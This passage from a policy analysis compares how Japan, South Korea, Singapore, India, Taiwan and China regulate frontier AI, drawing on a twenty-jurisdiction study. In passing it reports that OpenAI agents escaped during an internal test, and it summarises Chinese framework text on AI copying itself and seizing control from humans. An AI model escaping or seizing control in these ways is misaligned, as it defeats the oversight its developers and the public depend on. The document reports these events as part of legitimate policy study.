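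The AI Basic Act may nonetheless grow in importance. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the strategy committee, said in November 2026 that other ministries would follow a common direction centred on the act when they write or amend their own laws (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Any gap in the act's basic terms could then spread into those laws.

One such gap, which could matter a good deal for frontier models, is that the act regulates companies that "provide" AI. At a seminar covered in 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out that a bank with its own loan-screening model could claim to provide loans, not AI, and so fall outside the law. She wanted the government to rule out that reading. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal research could make the same argument. The life-cycle wording of Article 32 suggests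 that the duty should begin during development, but a company that has provided nothing to anyone could still dispute that it is an AI business. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they escaped in July 2026.

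## Japan and the case that Asian states keep their own designs

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no counterpart to South Korea's Article 32. It sets no compute threshold and no duties for very large models, which makes it the best evidence against the adoption view. On the rival view, Asian governments passed these laws to promote an industry, and they manage the dangers of AI in their own ways, through official guidance, existing law for each kind of harm, and public bodies that can test models themselves. On this view, "risk assessment" in their documents refers to ordinary good management, which companies practised long before frontier safety frameworks existed. Even South Korea partly fits this view, since only one of the 46 articles in its act sets safety duties for very large systems.

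The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications makes a serious case for such a design. It argues in its guidelines that laws lag behind the technology and that detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations", so it chose to set goals and encourage companies to meet them voluntarily.

Japan also has no frontier developer of its own to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the places where, by outside estimates, no local company has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A Japanese duty to write safety frameworks would fall on foreign companies that Tokyo can neither license nor tax. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the paper also lists South Korea, which legislated for such models anyway.

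### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) has only 28 articles, most of which give tasks to the government. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to promote AI as a foundation of the Japanese economy. The definition of AI in Article 2 covers everything from spam filters to frontier models, and no later article singles out the larger systems. The basic principles include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and making Japanese industry more competitive. One paragraph covers misuse, with crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as its examples. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* summarises the aim as becoming the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

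Companies have one firm obligation, set out in Article 7. Anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the act. A company's duties therefore depend on what the government asks of it. Universities, other research institutes and ordinary citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate.

Most of the act's measures involve spending money or sharing resources, such as funding research, opening up computing facilities and training specialists. Two articles deal with risk.

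Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow the "purport of the international norms". It doesn't specify which norms, so the government can bring in foreign ideas, including parts of the frontier safety template, without going back to parliament.

Under Article 16, the government collects information on how people are developing and using AI, analyses cases in which misuse or bad methods have infringed citizens' rights and interests, and considers what to do about them. It can then give guidance, advice or information to companies and research institutes, or take "other necessary measures". The article is mainly about harm that has already happened. A general clause on "other research and studies" probably lets officials examine a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, but they would need the developer's help. The act gives them no power to enter premises, order a company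 to hand over documents or take a model off the market.

In response to the Hugging Face break-in, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions under a law that provides for fines. The Japanese government could ask the same questions, and Article 7 of Japan's AI act would arguably oblige both companies to answer, but the act sets no fine for refusing.

Article 18 requires a Basic Plan for AI, which the cabinet must approve. Articles 19 to 24 set up the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters to draft the plan and coordinate policy. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. This sets AI policy at cabinet level and leaves enforcement to the ministries, each of which has its own statutes.

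Japan keeps its penalties in statutes outside the AI Promotion Act. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) states that the country promotes AI safety "mainly" through soft law, but it also lists binding laws on privacy, copyright, unfair competition, road traffic, drones and unauthorised access to computers. For example, a 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets companies share personal data with third parties without consent if the data is used solely for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and it introduces penalties for companies that break the conditions.

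This division of labour is sensible for everyday harms, since a privacy regulator knows more about data leaks than a new AI agency would. It works less well for catastrophic risks. The law on unauthorised access can punish someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, but as the factsheet describes them, none of these laws requires the developer to check before release whether its model could make such an attack easy.

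### The guideline of December 2025

The government first used Article 13 on 19 December 2025, when the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters issued its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The guideline applies to research institutes, public bodies, citizens and companies, including foreign ones, and aims to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts". It lists ten elements to consider, among them safety, fairness, privacy, fair competition and innovation. It deliberately sets no single standard of appropriateness and leaves each organisation to apply the elements according to its size, its role and the risks of its AI.

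Some of the advice to developers resembles the EU Code. They should set up a process to identify, assess and address risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, involve management in monitoring it, and disclose relevant information. They should also look for ways criminals could misuse their systems, including for cyberattacks and fraud, and take steps to prevent unintended behaviour. According to a footnote, it is "desirable" to combine internal tests with independent external ones, using techniques such as red teaming, a form of adversarial testing.

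But the guideline mostly concerns other problems, such as false information, deepfakes, the origin of training data and the treatment of copyright holders, whom developers of influential AI should try to find ways to compensate. It has no capability thresholds and does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control. Developers should keep risk at "an acceptable level", but they decide for themselves what is acceptable and are not asked to do so before they see a model's test results.

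The guideline's advice applies to companies that "develop and provide" AI products and services, and to research institutes when they provide their AI to third parties. A laboratory that kept its most capable model for internal research could argue that neither part covers it, much as it could under the South Korean act. This matters less in Japan, because even a laboratory that the guideline covers faces no legal penalty for ignoring it.

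### What the Basic Plan says about frontier models

Four days after the guideline, the cabinet approved the first plan required by Article 18, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025). Its stated aims were to achieve "Japan Rebooted" through trustworthy AI and to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan responded to concern that few Japanese people and businesses were using AI and that the country was falling behind in development and investment. Governance was one of the plan's four policy areas, alongside using AI, building it and adapting society to it.

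The cabinet replaced the plan on 14 July 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), officials drafted the revision with Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos in mind and emphasised the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) refers repeatedly to "highly capable frontier AI". It doesn't define the term, by compute or otherwise, and it creates no legal category of frontier models with special duties. About half the references describe frontier AI as a tool for defence. The government wants to use such models to find weaknesses in its own systems and those of critical infrastructure, and it will warn software vendors to look for vulnerabilities before attackers do. The plan also mentions terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive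 weapons, but it assigns the lead to the National Police Agency and contains no requests or requirements for the companies whose models might help a terrorist.

The template's closest equivalent in the plan is the work of the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which carries out technical evaluations of AI models. The institute had already published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming in 2024. Under the new plan it will:

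- evaluate frontier models "proactively" for threats to national security, and assess what they can do in cybersecurity
- collect and share information from around the world on vulnerabilities and incidents
- hire more technical specialists and build the computing environments that evaluations need
- pass its results to the ministries, which are supposed to use them to improve rules and guidelines.

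The last task matters because an evaluation does little good if nobody acts on it. But the plan doesn't require developers to submit their models or authorise AISI to delay a release. AISI can test any model already on sale, or one that a developer agrees to share. Once a model is on sale, however, anyone else can use it too, so an evaluation can no longer prevent the first misuse.

The government could still change course. In the plan, it promised to keep reviewing its rules, "including the AI Act", because of the risks from frontier models, and AISI's factsheet says the need for regulation is under consideration. A review would not necessarily lead to stricter rules. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reported that a new body would "drastically overhaul" the legal frameworks for AI to speed up its use across government and business. In May 2026 the Liberal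 Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) called for a shift from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust", which leaves open whether developers would face new duties.

### How guidance can bind

On the separate-design view, guidance can regulate frontier AI in Japan because Japanese companies often treat it as an order. A reader used to European or American law might conclude instead that Japan has left frontier AI unregulated.

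The best evidence comes from an unnamed Japanese expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed to check their findings. The expert said that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", and gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The guidance named no supplier, but everyone concerned understood which one the government meant.

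This is one person's account, and the example involves an industry with long-standing ties to its ministry. A domestic telecommunications company needs the ministry's goodwill for years to come, but an American developer that sells subscriptions to Japanese customers over the internet depends on that goodwill far less. Because the frontier models are mostly American, the custom probably works best on companies that don't build the most dangerous systems.

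Government purchasing is a more dependable form of pressure because it also reaches foreign companies. A supplier can refuse the government's terms, but it then loses the contract. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline on how its ministries should buy and use generative AI. Schwab and colleagues found that a 2026 version imposes testing and conformity requirements through check sheets used in procurement. A system must pass verification before release and again after any major update to its underlying model. The guideline also sets separate rules for public bodies and their suppliers on reporting AI incidents.

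The contracts are becoming more valuable. The government is providing its own generative AI service, GENAI, to 180,000 employees and plans to add AI agents to it. It also wants to avoid depending on any single supplier, which should make a threat to buy elsewhere more believable. But a check sheet can only protect against the dangers it lists, and a ministry mostly needs to know whether a system is accurate and keeps data secure. A model that passed could still help someone design a pathogen, and a company could keep selling a product to the public after a ministry rejected it.

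Publicity is another possible sanction. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide by practising lawyers, advises that the government may publish the name of a company that breaches its obligations under the act. Article 16 doesn't mention publishing names, so the lawyers presumably rely on the power to provide information or the power to take other necessary measures. Publicity could hurt a company that sells to cautious Japanese businesses, but the government would first have to explain what the company had breached, which would be awkward if the company had only ignored a guideline that the government calls voluntary.

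Little is public about how the government has used Article 16. In the second plan, it promises to make its research and studies under the article "more agile", which suggests that this work had already begun. The plan cites public concern over cases involving people's likenesses, voices and copyrights, but it doesn't describe any guidance to a particular company. These cases are also very different from the catastrophic risks in the template.

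### Japan on the nine points

The table separates the act from the soft law around it, because almost everything that resembles the template is in the soft law.

| | AI Promotion Act (binding) | Guidelines, procurement rules and Basic Plan (soft law) | Compared with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Any AI | Any AI; a government purchase for the check sheets | No tier for frontier models |
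| 2. Named catastrophic risks | None | Cyberattacks; weapons terrorism as a police matter | Partial |
| 3. Limits set in advance | None | None; "an acceptable level" of risk | Missing |
| 4. Written framework | None | A risk management process | Partial and voluntary |
| 5. Model evaluation | None | Internal and external tests "desirable"; tests for government suppliers; AISI evaluations | Partial |
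| 6. Incident reporting | None by developers | Public bodies and their suppliers | Partial, government use only |
| 7. Duty to halt | None | None | Missing |
| 8. Outside scrutiny | Government studies and advice | AISI, without power to compel access | Partial |
| 9. Penalties | None | Loss of contracts, possible publicity | Missing in law |

The view that Asian states keep their own designs is right about Japan's act, which has almost nothing in common with the Western template. The act gives the state most of the tasks that the template gives developers, and asks companies to help. South Korea wrote some of those tasks into law as duties for developers, with a small fine for violations.

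Japan's approach is harder to call an Asian design. Schwab and colleagues group Japan with the United Kingdom and Canada as places where the government builds the capacity to evaluate models and developers take part by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate either. The UK helped to create the template for companies when it co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, but it chose an approach like Japan's for its own law. The difference between Japan and the EU may depend less on region than on whether a government wants a frontier AI statute.

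The evidence that a state can replace the developer's duties with its own expertise is also weak so far. A developer knows months ahead what it is training and can test the model at every stage, while a public institute sees only what the developer shows it. The design also depends on developers choosing to act on the institute's warnings. If AISI found that an unreleased model could run a large cyberattack alone, it could warn the developer and the ministries, but the developer could legally release the model the next day.

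### The Hiroshima route

The main objection to the separate-design view is that Japan has already accepted much of the template through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under Article 13, the Japanese government must follow international norms, and the December 2025 guideline lists the Hiroshima code among the norms that companies should use. A developer that followed the guideline conscientiously would therefore also follow the code.

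The G7 published the code in October 2023, and several of its eleven actions closely match the duties in the template. Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing. They should also watch for misuse and incidents once a system is in use, publish its capabilities and limitations, share information about incidents with governments and other companies, disclose their risk management policies, and protect model weights from theft. The risks they should consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code names all three of the usual catastrophic risks, while the Seoul commitments, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and South Korea's Article 32 each name fewer. The remaining actions cover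 subjects outside the template, such as labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and copyright, and using AI to address global problems.

The reporting scheme lets companies show what they do to follow the code. The G7 agreed on a questionnaire in December 2024, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run the scheme since February 2025. Companies describe how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and organise their internal governance, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

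The Japanese companies Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank were among those that pledged to take part in the scheme when it opened. By March 2026, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, 25 organisations had submitted reports, nine of them Japanese companies. No Japanese company was among the sixteen that first signed the Seoul commitments, so Japanese industry seems to prefer the Hiroshima scheme. The guideline encourages participation by suggesting that openness about risk management will raise a company's value and give it a competitive advantage.

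The objection holds for the parts of the template that concern good practice. If companies follow the code, Japan has risk assessment, external testing, public reporting and a list of catastrophic risks, all without a frontier AI statute. A reader who looked only at the AI Promotion Act would miss this. The objection also weakens the claim that Japan's approach to risk is home-grown, since the guideline relies openly on an international text that six other governments also agreed to.

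The code fails on the same two points as South Korea's law. It tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it doesn't ask them to define a substantial risk in advance or to publish a threshold that outsiders could check. A company can therefore decide after testing that a risk isn't substantial without breaking an earlier promise.

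The reporting scheme is also limited because it relies on companies' own accounts, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty. Participation was growing slowly, from 24 organisations in December 2025 to 25 three months later. The questions are about what a company does, so a company with no capability thresholds can truthfully say so, and the OECD will publish that answer alongside the others.

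## The view that the wording spreads without the legal force

A third view of Asian AI rules is that governments largely agree on which subjects AI policy should cover but differ on what they are willing to compel. On this view, Japan and South Korea are both examples of the trend. Japan endorses an international code that names the main catastrophic risks, but no Japanese law makes a developer follow it. South Korean law requires risk assessment for the largest models, but the maximum fine is about $20,300.

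The third view combines part of the evidence for each of the other two. Terms such as "risk assessment" and "incident reporting" now appear in policy documents across Asia, as the adoption view predicts, but few of those documents oblige a developer to do anything, which fits the separate-design view. If the third view is right, counting how many of a country's documents resemble the frontier safety template won't show how well the country controls frontier AI.

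Schwab and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their August 2026 working paper, concluding that governments "converge on form, but diverge on force".

### How the twenty-jurisdiction study worked

Four of the paper's five authors took part in a research programme at Arcadia Impact. The fifth works for The Future Society, a non-profit that co-leads a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and capabilities of AI. The five studied nineteen governments and the EU, but left out the United States and China because they wanted to know how places without a frontier developer govern models built elsewhere. Their results therefore can't show whether the third view is true of China.

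The authors looked for rules in four areas:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it
- prohibitions, together with monitoring for breaches and serious incidents
- reporting of serious incidents after they happen.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They didn't accept news reports or summaries as sources. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules on risks specific to such AI. Any rule on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counted automatically.

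This left 101 documents. The team normally recorded each relevant section as one provision, noting who had to act and how strongly the text was worded. They recorded each document's legal status separately, because a guideline can use the word "must" and still carry no penalty. Most of the 94 "must" requirements they found were in documents that aren't binding law.

They also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas and an outside expert who reviewed the results couldn't name a document the team had missed. If they couldn't complete the search, they marked the area as uncertain. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

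Recording confirmed absences is an improvement on policy trackers that list only existing rules, where a blank can mean either that there is no rule or that nobody looked. But a confirmed absence shows only that the researchers looked and found no rule. It doesn't show that a government considered a duty and rejected it, which would be much stronger evidence of where its policy is heading.

### Shared subjects, little binding law

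Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

The gap between wording and legal force is clearest in evaluation. The team found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow or require assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Most of the 136 provisions name a type of test but don't define a failing result. A developer could run every recommended test, get alarming results and still release the model without departing from the guidance.

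Incident reporting is rarer. The paper identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend it, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are EU law, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazilian courts.

The figure of sixteen jurisdictions is generous, because a government can "address" an area through a strategy or a bill that never passes. Chile appears to be included because of a bill introduced in 2024, which two Chilean experts told the authors they expected to go no further in its present form. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as fifteen, and Taiwan may explain the difference. The main results table lists evaluation provisions for Taiwan, but the text says it has none, and without them Taiwan would cover only two areas.

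The 22% figure, however, may understate the pressure on companies. The authors classify another 55 provisions as enforceable soft law because the bodies that issued them have enforcement powers. With these included, at most 37% of provisions carry some compulsion. But many of the 55 come from financial regulators writing to the banks they supervise, and a bank that ignores its regulator risks losing its licence, a threat that usually doesn't apply to frontier developers.

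A more serious problem for the third view is that the four areas are much broader than the template and would fit most ordinary product-safety rules. The study has no separate category for written safety frameworks or for limits set in advance, and it leaves out companies' voluntary promises, including the Seoul commitments. It therefore shows that governments share a general vocabulary of safety regulation, but not that they share the template's specific wording.

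The more specific results suggest that the template's most distinctive wording has spread much less than the headline result implies. None of the 127 prohibitions in the data takes effect at a defined capability threshold. Eleven risk-assessment provisions mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only six of those call for an assessment before release, and five of the six are in EU documents.

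### South Korea and Japan in the data

South Korea has sixteen provisions, eight of them binding. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only jurisdiction in the sample, apart from the EU, to have imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI on its own initiative. Five of its binding provisions concern risk assessment, compared with one for the EU. Schwab and colleagues usually count one provision per section, so a law divided into more sections gets a higher count, and the difference doesn't mean that South Korea is five times as strict.

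According to the same paper, South Korea's act names none of the catastrophic risks, and neither the act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The science ministry's draft notification would add one. The only existing reporting provision the paper identifies is in the financial regulator's AI guidelines of January 2026, which ask financial companies to immediately report any AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system.

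These guidelines go further than the EU Code in saying that a Korean financial company should report if such an incident may occur. Under the Code, a developer first decides whether a near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no fixed deadline or penalty, and don't apply to the developer that built the model.

Japan has 25 provisions, nine more than South Korea. They cover all four areas but none is binding, so judged by law alone, Japan fits the third view better than any other country in the sample. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it isn't included in the count, presumably because it never singles out general-purpose AI.

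The authors warn, however, against judging Japan by law alone. Their method records what documents require, and they learned only from an interview that Japanese companies may treat official guidance as an order. They conducted interviews about only three countries (Canada, Chile and Japan), so they could easily have missed similar habits elsewhere in Asia.

### Whether South Korea makes developers test their models

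The paper's abstract contradicts its section on evaluation. The abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the section lists two such duties, in Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. If Article 30 did require developers to test their models, South Korea would be closer to the template than its safety duties in Article 32 suggest.

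The statute supports the abstract. In the official English headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is called "Support for verification and certification", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 both begin "Obligation to ensure".

The heading alone doesn't settle what the article requires, but descriptions of the text support the same reading. According to *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". Users should give priority to certified systems, but the act doesn't explicitly require them to. ECIPE attributes the phrase about providers to Article 31, but that article concerns transparency, so the phrase almost certainly belongs to Article 30. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025)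 cites Articles 31 and 33 to 36 for the obligations on high-impact AI and doesn't mention Article 30.

Even this duty to try would not cover many frontier models. The act's definition of high-impact AI, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), does not name software development among its fields. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP and sold only for writing software would probably fall outside the category.

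The act uses similarly soft wording elsewhere. Under Article 35, as summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim, companies that use high-impact AI in their products "must endeavor" to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. Government buyers must give priority to products that have been assessed. Companies that sell to the state therefore have a commercial reason to comply, while others mostly need to show that they tried.

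Article 30 should therefore not count as a binding evaluation duty on developers, which leaves the EU as the only jurisdiction in the sample with one. Article 32 does require South Korean developers of qualifying models to assess risks, and a sensible developer would test its model to do so, but the article doesn't require testing. The error may have come from translation. Nobody on the team read Korean well enough to work without help, so they used AI-assisted translation and checked it by translating the text back and asking experts about any differences.

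### Singapore, India and Taiwan

Singapore has published a lot of guidance on testing, but none of it is binding. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions in thirteen Singaporean documents. One of these, AI Verify, is a voluntary testing framework that lists specific technical attacks for testers to try. Its 2025 version is also the only document outside the EU that calls for an assessment of weapons risks before release. In 2024, Singapore's framework for generative AI proposed a baseline set of required safety tests and recommended that companies report serious incidents, but it didn't define how serious an incident had to be. The only firm commitment on testing is the government's promise, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models itself.

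India has twenty provisions in nine documents. The only binding provision comes from the 2026 rules for online platforms and doesn't apply to model developers. The non-binding AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are closer to the template. They call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own, and for tests of whether people can control it. They also propose a national database of AI incidents that companies could report to without fear of a penalty. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India likewise recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to reporting in finance, to encourage companies to disclose problems quickly. This argument is reasonable, since a company that expects a fine may well hide a near miss. But it applies only to reporting, so it doesn't justify leaving testing voluntary.

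Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a risk classification framework in July 2026. It asks the authorities for each sector to classify AI risks in fifteen domains, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework is soft law, and Taiwan doesn't require developers to assess the weapons risks it lists. South Korea does require developers to assess risks, but its rules don't name weapons. Taiwan also has two binding statutes for particular sectors, but it appears to have no duty to report serious incidents, and its prohibitions mostly concern how people use AI.

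### A scoring framework for eight jurisdictions

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its authors work at the University of Illinois Chicago, the Vellore Institute of Technology in India and the University of Michigan Law School.

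The assessment scores all of each government's official AI policies together, so that one famous law doesn't stand for the rest. The criteria cover serious risks, institutions' ability to carry out the policies, coverage of the AI life cycle and protection for people affected by AI. Public benefit and responsible innovation form a separate part of the assessment. Each score cites the specific provision that supports it, so readers can check the judgement.

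The paper's scores deliberately exclude national wealth and computing power. The paper cites Singapore's commitment of S$1 billion to AI over five years, for example, but gives governments no credit for having a larger economy or more computers. It also records legal force separately, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. This suits the third view well, since it shows where a policy is detailed but legally weak.

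The comparison's main limitation here is its breadth, because a government could earn a good overall result through strong privacy rights and well-funded institutions while asking nothing of frontier developers. Prabhakar and colleagues assess only what policies provide on paper, and state that they don't estimate whether enforcement succeeds or what the policies achieve. They also chose the eight jurisdictions for their variety, so the results can't show how common any approach is worldwide.

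Schwab and colleagues didn't study enforcement either, so they don't know whether companies file the reports the rules call for or whether officials act on them. A voluntary rule that every developer follows may protect people better than a binding one that nobody enforces, and neither study can distinguish these cases.

### Delay or refusal

The main reply to the third view is that governments often adopt the wording before they give it legal force. A government may publish guidance while it learns how the technology works, build up the staff to supervise it, and pass a binding law later. If this is right, the lack of binding duties in Asia in 2026 shows only that the process is at an early stage.

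The EU is the usual example, but it supports the reply less than it seems to. Companies made their promises in Seoul before the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act applied. However, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, ten weeks after the summit, so legislators had settled its text before the companies' safety frameworks were due.

The parts of the Seoul commitments that go beyond Article 55 reappeared only in the EU Code, which is voluntary, so even in Europe the strictest wording does not yet have full legal force. The AI Act originally offered one possible way to change this, by allowing the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU. Schwab and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment removed that power, on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

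The order in which governments build their institutions gives the reply better support. Schwab and colleagues found that the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission all created the capacity to evaluate models before adding duties, which they call "capacity first, obligation deferred". This is a sensible order, but "deferred" implies that the obligation will eventually come. A Canadian expert interviewed for the study didn't expect economy-wide regulation to follow, because the government's priority was to commercialise AI.

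Some governments may also have a lasting reason not to act. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain those that have one and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. Schwab and colleagues discuss his argument at length and partly agree, suggesting that rules on the use of AI are better understood as a "distinct design" than as a shortfall. This brings them close to the separate-design view, since a government that never meant to regulate developers hasn't fallen short of its own aims.

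A government's actions can help distinguish delay from refusal. A government that is delaying would probably publish draft rules with dates, hire inspectors, or give its testing institute the power to demand access to models. One that has refused is more likely to defend voluntary action as the better policy, let bills lapse, or amend its AI laws repeatedly without adding duties for developers.

South Korea will provide the clearest test of this view. The ministry's current leniency will look like a delay in enforcing the law if it issues its draft notification with the reporting deadlines intact and then applies Article 32 to a particular model. It will look more like a refusal to enforce the law if the ministry replaces the notification with voluntary guidelines, or raises the compute threshold whenever a Korean model approaches it.

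The evidence from the other countries is mixed:

- Japan has passed an AI statute and approved two national plans without adding duties for frontier developers. This points towards refusal, although the cabinet has promised to keep reviewing the act.
- Singapore proposed required safety tests in May 2024 and still had no binding version when the study closed in July 2026. Two years is a long time in AI but not in legislation.
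- India has given reasons for avoiding penalties on incident reporting, so on that point its position is a choice.
- Taiwan has only just issued its risk framework, and it is too early to tell whether duties for developers will follow.

Schwab and colleagues recommend repeating their study after twelve months. A second round would be more informative if it tracked individual provisions instead of counting documents again. The case for delay would be much stronger if recommendations from 2026 had become binding law, or if new duties on developers had filled some of the 205 confirmed absences. The third view would be harder to dismiss if governments had only published more guidance on the same subjects.

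## Whether China's safety framework belongs to the template

China is the first real test of the three views, because supporters of each can cite it. Those who see adoption point to the AI Safety Governance Framework, in which official experts discuss weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control in terms an American developer would recognise. Those who see a separate design point to Chinese law, which requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment that mostly concerns content. Schwab and colleagues didn't study China, so the third view remains untested there.

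Both camps describe China accurately, but they refer to different documents. China's safety framework covers the dangers listed in the Western template but includes few of its steps. Several of those steps do appear in China's binding rules, where they apply to other dangers.

### Three versions in two years

TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online services, data and AI. TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The current version, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the state news agency.

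All three versions appeared during China's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, infer from the timing of version 2.0 that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though it also published an English translation. The government presented a different AI initiative at the United Nations a week after version 2.0 appeared. If they are right, the framework is better evidence of future Chinese rules than a diplomatic statement would be.

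The framework is not law. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in an announcement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. After version 3.0 was released, a foreign ministry spokesman said the framework sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A company can ignore any of these recommendations without breaking the law, unless another rule requires the same thing.

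Sheehan and Singer nevertheless expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. The history of AI labelling supports their prediction. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output. In January 2025 the committee published a draft plan of the standards it would need, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by October. But labels are easy to add, and a government that polices online content has its own reasons to want them. A rule that kept a dangerous but profitable model off the market would probably meet more resistance.

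### What TC260 recommends against each danger

Version 1.0 divided risks into flaws in the technology and dangers from its use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, but otherwise kept the same structure. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. TC260 pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures, but for the catastrophic risks these are much weaker than the warnings.

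TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 added that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer quote one countermeasure, already in version 1.0, which is that developers should exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This does little about retrieval, because a model can retrieve documents that were not in its training data. Version 1.0 also recommends tracing what people use AI systems for. That can work for a service on the developer's own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download. Neither measure requires developers to find out how much their models would help someone make or use these weapons.

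Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 was concerned that a flaw in one popular model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposed stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

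TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly check how their safeguards work. Chinese developers increasingly promote open models, so strict rules on them would hurt the industry. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek has set its own condition for withholding a model's weights.

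The passages on loss of control have changed the most. In 2024 TC260 described it as a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. In 2025 it added that this might happen through a sudden leap in intelligence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. The countermeasures in version 2.0 were to leave the final decision to humans at critical stages and to install "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

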